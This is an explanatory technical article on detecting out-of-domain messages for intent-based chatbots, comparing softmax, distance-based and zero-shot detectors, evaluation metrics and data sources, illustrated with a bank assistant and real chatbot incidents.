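# Detecting Out-of-Domain User Messages Without In-Domain Labels

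## Why an assistant must recognise requests it does not support

Out-of-domain detection identifies messages that a system cannot serve. It matters most for chatbots and voice assistants that carry out actions on a user's behalf. Such an assistant supports a fixed list of request types, which researchers call intents, such as "transfer money" or "check a balance". A message is in-domain if it belongs to one of the supported intents and out-of-domain, or OOD, if it belongs to none. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, called OOD messages "out-of-scope queries" and argued that every assistant will receive them, because most users don't know exactly what the assistant can do.

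A bank assistant might be able to check a balance, transfer money, freeze a card and report a lost card. If a customer types "how are my sports teams doing", one of the out-of-scope queries that Larson and colleagues collected, none of these actions fits. The assistant will pick one anyway unless its builder has added something to prevent it.

### How the forced choice works

The component that picks is an intent classifier. In most modern designs it has two parts. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the message into a list of numbers called an embedding. A final layer then turns the embedding into one raw number per intent, called a logit, and a higher logit means a better match. To get from logits to probabilities, the classifier applies the softmax function. With four intents and logits z₁ to z₄, the share of intent k is:

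pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄))

Every share is positive, the four shares sum to one, and the assistant runs the action with the largest share. Here is the sports question with invented logits:

| Intent | Logit | exp(logit) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a balance | 2.1 | 8.17 | 73% |
| Transfer money | 0.3 | 1.35 | 12% |
| Report a lost card | 0.1 | 1.11 | 10% |
| Freeze a card | −0.5 | 0.61 | 5% |

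So the customer asks about sport and gets an account balance, and the classifier's output puts the chance that this is right at 73%.

The number can be this high despite the poor match partly because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from each of the four logits, as if the message matched every intent far worse, shrinks each exponential by the same factor. That factor cancels between the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the shares stay the same. The 73% is therefore an estimate of how likely the top intent is, assuming the message is one of the four supported requests. The calculation leaves out the possibility that it is none of them.

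Training adds to the problem. A classifier learns only from in-domain examples, and training pushes the share of the correct intent towards 100% on those examples. It does not teach the classifier to spread the shares evenly on other kinds of text. If each logit is a plain weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, doubling every number in the embedding also doubles every logit. In the invented example, the logits become 4.2, 0.6, 0.2 and −1.0, and the share for "check a balance" rises from 73% to 95%. A message whose embedding lies further out than anything in the training data can therefore get a more confident answer than a familiar one.

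*Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2022) notes that deep classifiers have been widely observed to give high raw probabilities even to OOD inputs. The highest probability still carries some information, and the simplest detector flags any message for which it is low. Larson and colleagues (2019) tried this on 150 intents with BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned on their own data. BERT put 96% of the supported requests under the right intent and, with the cut-off chosen on separate validation data, caught 52% of the out-of-scope ones. Detectors have improved since then, but the softmax formula is the same. The approach also requires a classifier trained on examples with intent labels (here 100 per intent), which many builders do not have.

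Adding a fifth intent called "none of these" only partly solves the problem. When Larson and colleagues trained BERT with 100 out-of-scope examples as an extra category, it caught 40% of the out-of-scope test queries; with 250 examples it caught 59%. No system in their comparison caught more than 66%. The extra category has to cover sport, zip codes, contact lists and everything else people might type, and a few hundred examples can't represent all of it. Collecting the examples is also slow. When the researchers gave crowd workers prompts meant to draw out unsupported queries, only about 69% of the results were unsupported, and sorting them required someone who knew all 150 intents well.

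Many newer assistants use a large language model to choose from the list of supported requests. The model can answer that nothing on the list fits, so it is not mathematically forced to pick one. Whether it declines at the right times is an empirical question.

### What a wrong action costs

The harm from a misrouted message depends on the action it triggers. Showing a balance to someone who asked about sport is harmless, but messages that sound like banking are the most likely to trigger a harmful action. "Why did the shop decline my card this morning?" is not one of the four supported requests, but it shares most of its vocabulary with the two card intents, so the assistant might freeze a card that works. "Cancel the transfer to my landlord" is very similar to "transfer money", but making a transfer would be nearly the opposite of what the customer wants.

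Most real banks would ask for confirmation before moving money, but this protects customers less than it appears to when the same kind of system interprets both the request and the confirmation. In 2018 an Amazon Echo, a speaker with the Alexa voice assistant, recorded a couple's conversation at home and sent the audio to one of their contacts. According to the company's explanation, published by Fortune (2018), something like the word "Alexa" in background talk woke the device, which then interpreted the conversation that followed as a "send message" request. It played the question "To whom?" and matched more background talk to a name in the contact list. It then played the name back for confirmation and interpreted further talk as the word "right". WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation* reports that the couple found out when the man who had received the recording sent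 it back to them.

Amazon called the event very rare, which is easy to believe because it took four misinterpretations in a row. Each time, nobody was talking to the device, but the system settled on a supported interpretation. The event is a less clear example of a classifier being forced to choose among supported requests, because Amazon did not separate errors in transcribing the speech from errors in interpreting the words. If the speech recogniser had transcribed "send message", a detector that reads text would have received an ordinary supported request and let it through.

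In a more recent case, a driver in China crashed after using a voice command to switch off the reading lights in a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric crossover. It was night, in February 2026, and the car was on a highway. The headlights went off instead, and the car hit a barrier. Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, notes that the evidence is better than usual for such stories, with dashcam footage and confirmation from Mu Jun, a Lynk & Co sales executive. According to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*, the driver reportedly tried to turn the headlights back on by voice, and the system responded that the "operation could not be completed".

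This was an OOD failure only if the Z20 had no voice command for the reading lights alone, which is not clear from the coverage. If it had none, the request was unsupported and the system ran the nearest command it had. If it had one, the system confused two supported requests, a fault that OOD detection does not address. In either case, replying "I can't do that" would have done less harm, because the reading lights would simply have stayed on.

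Owners of other electric cars then tried similar commands. Ismail reports that specific requests to switch off the headlights mostly failed, while vague ones about "all lights" worked on some models. The manufacturers had blocked particular requests but not looser wordings. Lynk & Co responded by restricting the action itself. Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026) reports that, after a software update, drivers can switch off the headlights of a moving car only by hand. A bank can similarly prevent its chatbot from making large transfers. This limits the harm from every kind of misreading, OOD or otherwise, but makes the assistant less useful.

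Detecting OOD messages helps an assistant avoid wrong actions and helps its team identify directions for future development. Jin and colleagues give both reasons, as Larson and colleagues did three years earlier. The second is easy to overlook because the log doesn't show the misclassified requests as failures. Suppose that forty customers a week ask a bank's assistant to raise their card limit, and the classifier labels all forty messages "check a balance". The log then shows forty successful balance requests, and the product team concludes that customers like the balance feature. If the assistant had flagged the messages as OOD, the team could have read them together and seen what to build next.

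### An error that no OOD detector would catch

Some well-publicised chatbot failures have nothing to do with unsupported requests, and it helps to treat them separately. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes one. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that travellers could submit a ticket for the reduced rate within 90 days of its issue, even after travelling, but the airline's web page ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's reply and bought two flights, and the airline later refused the refund.

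Both sides agreed that Air Canada offers bereavement fares, and the chatbot's reply linked to the page about them, so the question was in-domain by any reasonable standard. An OOD detector would have correctly passed the message to the chatbot, and the customer would have received the same wrong answer. The equivalent at the bank is a customer who asks for a balance and sees the wrong figure.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the ruling does not identify which component failed. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", held the company responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay CA$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. This was one small claim, but the same reasoning seems to apply to misrouted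 messages. A bank whose assistant froze the wrong card probably could not avoid liability by blaming the classifier.

### When the assistant turns away a request it should serve

A detector can also wrongly flag an in-domain message, an error called a false rejection. Larson and colleagues considered this less serious than acting on an unsupported request, which gives the user a completely wrong response. When the assistant needlessly falls back, by declining, asking a question or passing the user to a person, the user can rephrase the request or at least learns what the assistant covers.

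This seems right as a general rule, but a fallback can also go badly. In January 2025 the British bank Virgin Money apologised after its chatbot scolded a customer, apparently because it had treated the bank's own name as an insult (Hogg, 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*). The customer, financial technology commentator David Birch, wanted to merge two ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts. International Business Times' *Virgin Money Forced to Apologize* quotes the chatbot's warning, "I won't be able to continue our chat if you use this language." The filter was presumably screening for abuse and not for unsupported requests, but the difference matters little to the customer. A check that runs before the assistant blocked an ordinary banking question, and rephrasing would not have come naturally because the offending word was the bank's name.

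Delay can matter more than rudeness. A customer who writes "someone has my card, stop it now" and gets "Sorry, I can't help with that" may lose money while looking for a phone number. So the balance between the two errors depends on the action, and a little arithmetic shows how much. Let p be the chance that a message is OOD, W the cost of acting wrongly on an OOD message, and F the cost of a needless fallback. Assume that correct handling costs nothing. Acting on the message then costs p × W on average, and falling back costs (1 − p) × F. Falling back is the cheaper choice when

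p > F / (F + W).

Suppose a mistaken transfer does 10 units of harm and a needless fallback does 1. The assistant should then fall back when the chance that the message is OOD exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. For freezing a card, falling back may well be the more harmful mistake. A needless freeze is a nuisance that the customer can undo, so it might do 2 units of harm, while ignoring a theft might do 20. The assistant should then fall back only when the chance that the message is OOD exceeds 20/22, or about 91%, so it should sometimes freeze a card despite a level of doubt that would stop a transfer.

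### Scores, thresholds and how to measure a detector

Detectors usually produce a score for how foreign a message looks rather than a trustworthy p, and the builder picks a threshold beyond which the assistant treats the message as OOD. Papers differ on whether a high score means foreign or familiar. Jin and colleagues use a score that is high for familiar text and flag messages that fall below the threshold. In the examples here, a high score means foreign.

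A detector with a threshold can go wrong in two ways. It can miss an OOD message, which then triggers some action, or it can falsely reject an in-domain one. Moving the threshold trades these errors against each other. Suppose that three in-domain messages to the bank assistant have scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD messages have scores of 3 and 5 (all invented). Each possible threshold gives a different bargain:

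| Flag scores of at least | OOD messages caught | In-domain messages falsely rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

No threshold classifies every message correctly, because the in-domain message at 4 has a higher, more foreign score than the OOD message at 3. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD message scores higher than a randomly chosen in-domain one, with ties counted as half. Two OOD and three in-domain messages make six pairs. The OOD message at 5 scores higher than all three in-domain messages, and the one at 3 scores higher than those at 1 and 2 but lower than the one at 4. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random guessing gives 50% on average, and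 a perfect detector gives 100%.

The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the share of OOD messages caught against the share of in-domain messages falsely rejected, with one point per row of the table. Its height is 1/2 as the share of false rejections goes from 0 to 1/3, and 1 from there to the right-hand edge. The area under it is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1, which is again 5/6.

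AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no bank would choose. The second common measure, FPR@95, uses a single threshold, the one just strict enough to catch 95% of OOD messages. It is the share of in-domain messages that the detector falsely rejects at that threshold, so lower is better. The example has two OOD messages, so catching 95% of them means catching both. That requires a threshold of 3, which rejects one in-domain message in three, giving an FPR@95 of 33%.

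The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detectors. On a set of question titles from the programming site Stack Overflow, Jin and colleagues compared two detectors with AUROCs of 79.8% and 83.7%, a gap that looks modest. Their FPR@95 values were 61.6% and 36.8%, which are the shares of legitimate messages each would turn away if a builder insisted on catching 95% of OOD messages. Few banks could accept either result, even though the stronger detector's AUROC is above 80%. Neither measure reflects how common OOD messages are in real traffic, which strongly affects how many of a detector's flags are correct.

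FPR@95 also depends on which class a paper treats as positive. Jin and colleagues treat OOD as positive, and the definition above follows them. Other papers treat in-domain as positive, and FPR@95 then means the share of OOD messages the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-domain ones. For the five bank messages, accepting 95% of the in-domain messages means accepting all three, which puts the threshold above 4. The detector then accepts the OOD message at 3 and rejects the one at 5, so its FPR@95 is 50% instead of 33%, even though the scores are the same.

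## Deciding which problem you have

The data a builder already has largely determines which methods they can use to catch unsupported requests. Most cases fall into one of four situations. The numbers in the bank examples are invented.

| What the builder has | At the bank | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with intent labels | 400 messages, each marked with one of the four intents | Train a classifier, then score a message by the classifier's doubt or by its distance from each intent |
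| Messages without labels | The same 400 messages, unmarked | Score a message by how unusual it looks beside the whole set |
| Names or a description only | "Check a balance", "transfer money", "freeze a card", "report a lost card" | Ask a general-purpose model whether the message fits any name |
| OOD examples as well | Any of the above, plus 100 unsupported requests | Train or test a detector on the difference |

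A builder can have OOD examples alongside any of the other three kinds of material. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) sorts the research in much the same way, though it has no group for a builder who has category names but no messages. It reports that most work assumes labelled in-domain text, and that researchers have rarely studied the unlabelled case for language.

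Detectors trained on OOD examples usually score well, but the survey confirms the two drawbacks of a "none of these" intent, which are that collection is slow and a small set covers too little of what users will type. Some researchers generate OOD messages instead, for example by replacing phrases in in-domain ones. *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that when crowd workers checked 1,000 messages made this way, up to 39% still expressed a supported intent. At the bank, such a method might turn "freeze my card" into "block my card" and label the result OOD, and a detector trained on it would learn to reject a legitimate request.

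### Why a builder might have no labels

Jin and colleagues give two common cases, an early prototype and the extension of a working system to a new domain. In a prototype, the bank may have a folder of customer emails but no settled list of intents. In an extension, it may have labels for its card and payment requests but only unlabeled questions about mortgages.

The third case is a system that does no classification. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) give summarisation and topic modelling as examples in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*. If the bank uses a model to summarise complaint letters, there are no intents to label, but the tool still should not process a job application sent to the complaints address.

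### The problem without labels, stated formally

Xu and colleagues start from a collection of in-domain texts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and assume no knowledge of what OOD messages look like. The task is to design an anomaly score I and choose a threshold ε. For a new message u, the detector then applies this rule:

I(u) ≤ ε: accept u as in-domain

I(u) > ε: flag u as OOD

The builder can set ε from in-domain text alone. Suppose the bank holds back 200 of its messages, scores them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. Setting ε at the 190th score accepts 95% of those messages. The builder won't know how many OOD messages this threshold catches until someone collects a few to test on. Jin and colleagues pose the same problem but reverse the direction of the score.

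The rule doesn't refer to intents. Xu and colleagues ask whether u comes from the same distribution as x₁ to xₙ, but the bank needs to know whether the assistant can handle the request. A customer who types "yo kill my plastic asap" wants a supported action but words the request unlike other customers. "Why did the shop decline my card this morning?" is worded like the other messages but asks for something the assistant can't do. The survey by Lang and colleagues calls a change of style or setting a non-semantic shift, and a change to an unknown category a semantic shift. The bank wants to accept the first and flag the second, but a score learned from unlabelled text responds to both. Sometimes the text contains no information about the distinction that matters, a failure known as label blindness.

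Experiments on the unlabelled problem also mix the two kinds of shift. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, film reviews are in-domain and the OOD texts come from four unrelated collections, so style and subject change together. Their other test, much closer to the bank's situation, uses the 150-intent dataset of Larson and colleagues without the intent labels. The detector learns from 15,000 supported queries, then has to separate 4,500 new supported queries from 1,000 unsupported ones.

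### Where labels enter a supervised detector

Builders with labels usually start with the simple detector that Larson and colleagues tried, which flags a message when the classifier's highest class probability, called the maximum softmax probability, is low. This detector needs labels only to train the classifier.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the method and showed how misleading the probabilities can be. When a network trained to recognise handwritten digits was given random noise, its average confidence in the digit it chose was 91%. The score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually got even higher confidence. A detector can therefore work with inaccurate probabilities, as long as the two groups score differently.

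Their results on text varied with how close the OOD material was to the training data. A classifier trained to label film reviews as positive or negative separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 95%. A classifier trained on 15 newsgroup subjects reached only 75% when tested against five other newsgroup subjects. These models were small by today's standards, but near-OOD text is still harder to detect.

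The other well-known supervised method measures distance. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take a trained classifier, remove its final layer and use the embedding f(x) that remains. They then fit one Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud, to the embeddings of each class. All the clouds share a single shape, described by a covariance matrix Σ. For intent c with N_c examples out of N in total:

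μ_c = (1/N_c) × the sum of f(xᵢ) over examples labelled c

Σ = (1/N) × the sum of (f(xᵢ) − μ_c)(f(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ over all examples, each with the mean of its own class

score(x) = the smallest value, over all intents c, of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest intent. Mahalanobis distance is measured from the centre of the intent's cloud of examples, in units of the cloud's spread in each direction. Lee and colleagues negate the score, so a high value means the message is familiar. The method uses labels to train the encoder, to decide which examples to average for each mean, and to measure the spread around each mean.

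A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the difference labels make. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, with three balance requests at 1, 2 and 3 and three card-freeze requests at 9, 10 and 11. With labels, the means are 2 and 10 and the shared variance is 4/6, a standard deviation of about 0.82. A new message at 6 is 4 units from both means, or about 4.9 standard deviations, so it looks far out of domain. Without labels, a builder who fits one distribution to all six points gets a mean of 6, so the same message is at the centre and looks ordinary. The builder can try to recover the groups by clustering, as Jin and colleagues do.

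The distance method also recovers something that softmax discards. Multiplying out the squared distance to intent c gives

f(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹f(x) − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f(x) + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every intent, so it cancels when Bayes' rule turns the Gaussians into intent probabilities. The result has exactly the form of a softmax over weighted sums of the embedding. Lee and colleagues use this equivalence to justify fitting Gaussians to a softmax classifier's embeddings. But the cancelled term grows as an embedding moves away from the origin, whichever intent it resembles, and this is part of the information a detector needs.

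Lee and colleagues tested the method on images. In one test, they trained a network on photographs of ten kinds of object and used pictures of house numbers as OOD inputs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the in-domain photographs, the maximum softmax probability caught 32% of the house numbers and the basic distance score caught 55%. Adding a small calculated disturbance to each image and combining distances from several layers of the network raised the distance score's detection rate to 96%. The disturbance has no direct equivalent for text, because a builder can't shift a word by a tiny amount.

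### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

Papers use "unsupervised OOD detection" for two different problems. Jin and colleagues use it for detection without OOD examples, which includes methods that rely heavily on intent labels. Xu and colleagues use "unsupervised" in their title to mean detection without in-domain labels. A builder without labels who searches for "unsupervised" methods will therefore find many that won't work for them. Which problem a method addresses depends on whether it uses intent labels in training and whether it uses OOD examples anywhere.

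Researchers often use out-of-domain (OOD) examples for tuning, even when they train without them. Jin and colleagues train without labels or OOD text, but they choose settings such as the number of clusters on a validation set that includes OOD messages, 1,500 of them for one dataset. A bank with only in-domain messages could not tune the method this way and would probably get somewhat worse results than the published ones.

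The term "zero-shot classification" is similarly ambiguous. It normally means assigning texts to categories given only by name or description. Xu and colleagues use it for a baseline that learns nothing about intents. They train a model to tell in-domain text from general text taken from books and Wikipedia, then apply the maximum softmax probability.

### Which category, and whether any fits

Zero-shot classification in the normal sense is the natural tool for a builder who has only a list of names. One influential version, from Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, relies on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text makes another true. It works as follows:

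1. Turn each category into a sentence, such as "this text is about sports".
2. Give an entailment model the message together with one of these sentences. The model has learned from general collections of sentence pairs and has seen no examples labelled with the categories.
3. Read off the probability that the message entails the sentence.
4. Repeat for each category and choose the one with the highest probability.

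The wording of the sentences matters a lot. On Yahoo questions with ten categories, an ensemble of Yin and colleagues' models chose the correct category 48% of the time when the sentences contained the category names, and 26% when they contained dictionary definitions. Newer models do better, but a builder who has only category names should still try several wordings.

Out-of-domain (OOD) detection means deciding whether a message fits any of the known categories. A zero-shot classifier decides which category fits, and researchers usually test it only on messages that belong to one of them, a criticism Jin and colleagues make of earlier work on zero-shot intents. The same assumption that every message fits a category makes an ordinary softmax classifier answer a question about sport with an account balance.

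Research on the "which category" question is active. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark of 22 English datasets covering sentiment, topic, intent and emotion, compares several types of model, from entailment-style classifiers to large language models. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, gave 41 language models a message and a complete list of valid labels, and measured how often each returned the right label. They did not test whether a confidence threshold would let a model abstain, so their ranking does little to help a builder choose a model that can detect when no label fits.

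The entailment method combines the two questions easily, because each category gets its own yes-or-no decision. Yin and colleagues choose "none" when no category gets a yes. This was necessary for one of their test collections, about needs and dangers in emergencies, because almost a third of its texts fit none of the 11 categories. Writing e_k for the entailment probability of intent k, the OOD score is

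score(x) = 1 − the largest of e₁, e₂, …, e_K

This works only if the probabilities stay independent. If the four bank intents get 30%, 12%, 4% and 1%, none is likely. Dividing each by their total of 47% makes them sum to 100% and raises the 30% to 64%, which again assumes that some intent fits.

A language model can answer the questions together from one prompt. The prompts in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) list the possible intents and also define a label for messages outside them. The other option is to run a detector built from unlabelled messages before the zero-shot classifier, which is how Jin and colleagues suggest using their method.

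### One message in three situations

A customer asks the bank's assistant, "Why did the shop decline my card this morning?" None of the four intents covers this question. The numbers here are invented.

| What the builder has | What the detector computes | Threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled messages | Softmax shares: report a lost card 48%, freeze a card 41%, check a balance 9%, transfer money 2% | Flag if the largest share is below 70% | Flagged |
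| Unlabelled messages | Distance from the centre of all 400 messages: 1.8 | Flag if above 2.6 | Accepted |
| Names only | Entailment of "the customer wants to…": freeze a card 30%, report a lost card 12%, check a balance 4%, transfer money 1% | Flag if the largest is below 50% | Flagged |

The detector built from unlabelled messages accepts the question because many of the 400 messages are about cards and the question is close to them. The assistant would still need some way to choose an action, since distance from the whole collection does not identify an intent.

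With only names, the outcome depends on how the sentence is worded. "The customer wants to freeze a card" is false of this message, so its probability should be low. "This message is about cards" is true of it, so an assistant that used this sentence to represent the card intents would accept the question. Sentences of the form "this is about X" suit topics, and a bank that wants to separate actions from topics should write the action into the sentence.

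With labels, the detector correctly flags the message, but it does so because the classifier splits the probability between two card intents, which makes the largest share low. A customer who writes "I've lost my card, please block it" could produce nearly the same split, and the detector would flag that message too, even though it fits two supported intents.

### The objection that labels are no cure

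Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this problem affects the whole field. Softmax-based scores measure whether a classifier is uncertain about which known label to give. Distance-based scores measure whether an input has unusual features. Neither measures whether the input belongs to none of the known categories, and in their view no adjustment to the scores will fix this.

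A classifier can be uncertain about an in-domain input or confident about an out-of-domain one. Li and colleagues found that image classifiers were uncertain about in-domain photographs showing several known objects. Softmax-type scores separated these from truly OOD photographs with an AUROC of only about 60%. The lost-card message above is a similar case for the bank. "Cancel the transfer to my landlord", however, might get a 97% share for "transfer money", because it contains all the words that separate transfers from the other three intents.

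Distance scores fail when the encoder hasn't learned the features that distinguish out-of-domain inputs from in-domain ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and their embeddings overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Labels caused part of this failure, because the network could ignore differences that didn't help it separate the labelled classes. Similarly, an encoder trained to separate four bank intents may not learn to separate "freeze my card" from "unfreeze my card" if unfreezing is not one of the four.

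Their evidence from language is weaker than it looks. They tested BART, a language model trained to classify sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral, on pairs from two other collections. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-domain pairs, detectors using softmax-type scores also accepted 95% to 96% of the pairs from the first collection, no better than random guessing, and 83% to 88% from the second. But the first collection consists of pairs written about image captions, and the same three labels apply to them. The closest equivalent at the bank is a supported request in an unfamiliar style, which the assistant ought to accept. The image experiments with new categories are better evidence for the objection.

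Builders without labels can model how probable each message is among in-domain text and flag the improbable ones, but this method can still misjudge which messages are OOD. Li and colleagues give an example in which in-domain values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow a curve of the same shape centred on 2. A perfect model of the in-domain values rates −3 and 3 as equally improbable, though only 3 is likely to be OOD. Working through the example gives an AUROC of about 86% for a score based on this model. A score that treats larger values as more likely to be OOD gets 92%, but choosing it requires knowing on which side the OOD values lie. Whether a message is OOD depends on how common such messages are among unsupported requests as well as among supported ones, and in-domain text, labelled or not, gives information only about the supported ones.

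The natural remedy is to add OOD examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third, "unseen" class. It handled bottles and cans well, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than anything in the unseen class. Larson and colleagues similarly found that an extra out-of-scope category helps with the kinds of OOD message that the builder thought to include.

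The objection is a persuasive argument that no score learned only from in-domain data can reliably detect every kind of OOD message, but such scores can still be useful. The film-review classifier separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 95%, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. They also find that larger models with broader training do better, because they learn more features than any one task requires. For the bank, this means trusting a detector least on near OOD messages, and testing it on unsupported banking requests instead of questions about sport.

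### What labels still buy

In-domain labels are still worth having. Jin and colleagues compared detectors on four datasets, and the best label-based detector had the highest AUROC on each, though its lead was large only on the Stack Overflow titles.

Labels also help decide what the domain is. Li and colleagues describe a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If every breed is equally common, a precise model assigns each breed the same probability. If the collection has as many cats as dogs, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so the model assigns every dog a probability 100 times lower and dogs look more foreign than cats. Someone who only wants to detect other animals would call this absurd. Labeling each example "dog" or "cat" lets the detector disregard differences between breeds. At the bank, the labels mark "stop my card" and "block my Visa" as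 the same request.

Labels also help with setting thresholds. The assistant should fall back at a lower level of doubt for transfers than for card freezes, but a detector that produces one number for the whole domain can't do this on its own, because its score doesn't identify the action the assistant is about to take. Either a classifier trained on labels or a zero-shot classifier can supply the intent. Labelled test messages also show which customers' messages the detector rejects. If lost-card reports make up 5% of the traffic, a detector with an overall false rejection rate of 5% could be rejecting every one of them.

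For a small service, labelling may take so little time that the bank need not work without labels. Four intents at 100 examples each need 400 messages, which one person could label in a little over an hour, assuming ten seconds per message. This works only when the list of intents is settled, so it would not help a prototype whose team is still deciding what the assistant should do, or a summariser that has no intents to label.

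## Collecting the unlabelled text, and what it cannot tell you

A builder who works without labels still has to decide which messages count as examples of the domain. The usual sources are logs from an existing chat service, help-desk tickets, and messages written by staff or generated by a language model. Each differs from what customers will type to the finished assistant.

### Four sources of text

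Logs come closest to real use. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) uses 6,492 messages from the logs of the researchers' own deployed assistant, each labelled by hand with one of 42 intents. A prototype has no logs, though, and a bank that adds mortgages to a card assistant will have few messages that mention them. Logs also contain requests that the system never supported.

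Help-desk tickets are available before a chatbot is built, but customers write differently to a person than to a chatbot. They explain the background and often ask for several things at once. Tickets probably also over-represent problems that customers couldn't solve themselves, which an assistant with four simple actions can't solve either.

Staff can write messages for exactly the supported requests, but they don't write like customers. *HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect. Domain experts at the chatbot company Haptik studied past queries and then wrote training messages in imitation of real users. The test set was the first message that each user sent to three live chatbots over 15 days, and these messages contained slang, spelling mistakes and mixtures of languages. Even with the threshold so low that the systems rejected very little, the best system on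 each chatbot put only 67% to 84% of the supported messages under the right intent. The same kinds of system scored above 90% on collections that crowd workers had written. These systems used labels, but a detector built from the staff's messages without labels would have the same trouble, because ordinary customers' messages would differ from the staff's.

Staff also can't write about events that haven't happened yet. One of the chatbots belonged to a mattress retailer, and during the pandemic customers asked it how the company would deliver in a lockdown. The retailer had no intent for this, and all four commercial platforms in the test treated the question as a request to check a delivery postcode.

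A smaller problem is that one person's messages resemble each other. When Larson and colleagues split their crowd-written queries into training and test sets, they kept each worker's queries in one set, so that no detector was tested on a writer it had been trained on. A bank that holds back some staff-written messages for testing should do the same.

Generated messages are easy to produce and can cover every supported request evenly. But they reflect the builder's description of the service and what the model has learned about customers in general, and they are likely to be tidier than real messages. They can also be mislabelled. Many of the generated OOD messages that Lang and colleagues had checked were actually supported requests, and the opposite error seems just as possible.

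For the bank, a sensible collection would combine staff-written messages, which cover all four actions, with logged messages that a person has checked.

### What unsupported messages do to the model

The checking matters because unsupported requests can make up a large part of a log. Of the first messages Arora and colleagues collected, 166 of 397 were out of scope for the mattress retailer (42%), 539 of 991 for a seller of fitness supplements (54%) and 708 of 983 for a gaming company (72%). These figures overstate the share of unsupported requests, because the researchers counted every message in a non-Latin script or a mixture of languages as out of scope, but even half these shares would be large.

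Researchers call the share of foreign examples in a training set the contamination ratio. *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2023) reports that models which assume clean data get worse rapidly as this ratio rises. A small calculation shows why. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, with supported messages centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The log also contains many requests to raise a card limit, which the bank doesn't support, and these centre on 5 with the same spread. If they make up a share ε of the log, a single bell curve fitted to everything has

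mean = 5ε

variance = 1 + 25ε(1 − ε)

The distances below are in standard deviations of the fitted curve, and all the numbers are invented.

| Share of limit requests in the log | Distance of a typical supported message | Distance of a typical limit request |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 54% | 1.0 | 0.9 |

At 10% the limit requests still stand out, though less clearly. At 40% they look almost as ordinary as the supported messages, and at 54% the supported messages look more unusual. A threshold set on the same log would also be less reliable, because the held-back messages would include limit requests.

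This example assumes that the unsupported messages resemble each other. Scattered ones do less damage because they don't create a new centre. *RoSAS* (2023), a study of 11 datasets on subjects such as fraud and network attacks, found that detection generally got worse as contamination rose from 0% to 8%. On some datasets most detectors barely changed, perhaps because the added anomalies were isolated points that are easy to filter out. On others the hidden anomalies blurred the boundary. In a bank's log, stray chat about sport would be scattered, while a popular request that the assistant doesn't support would form a cluster. Automatically cleaning the log by discarding the strangest messages and refitting the model would mostly remove the scattered messages, which are the less harmful ones.

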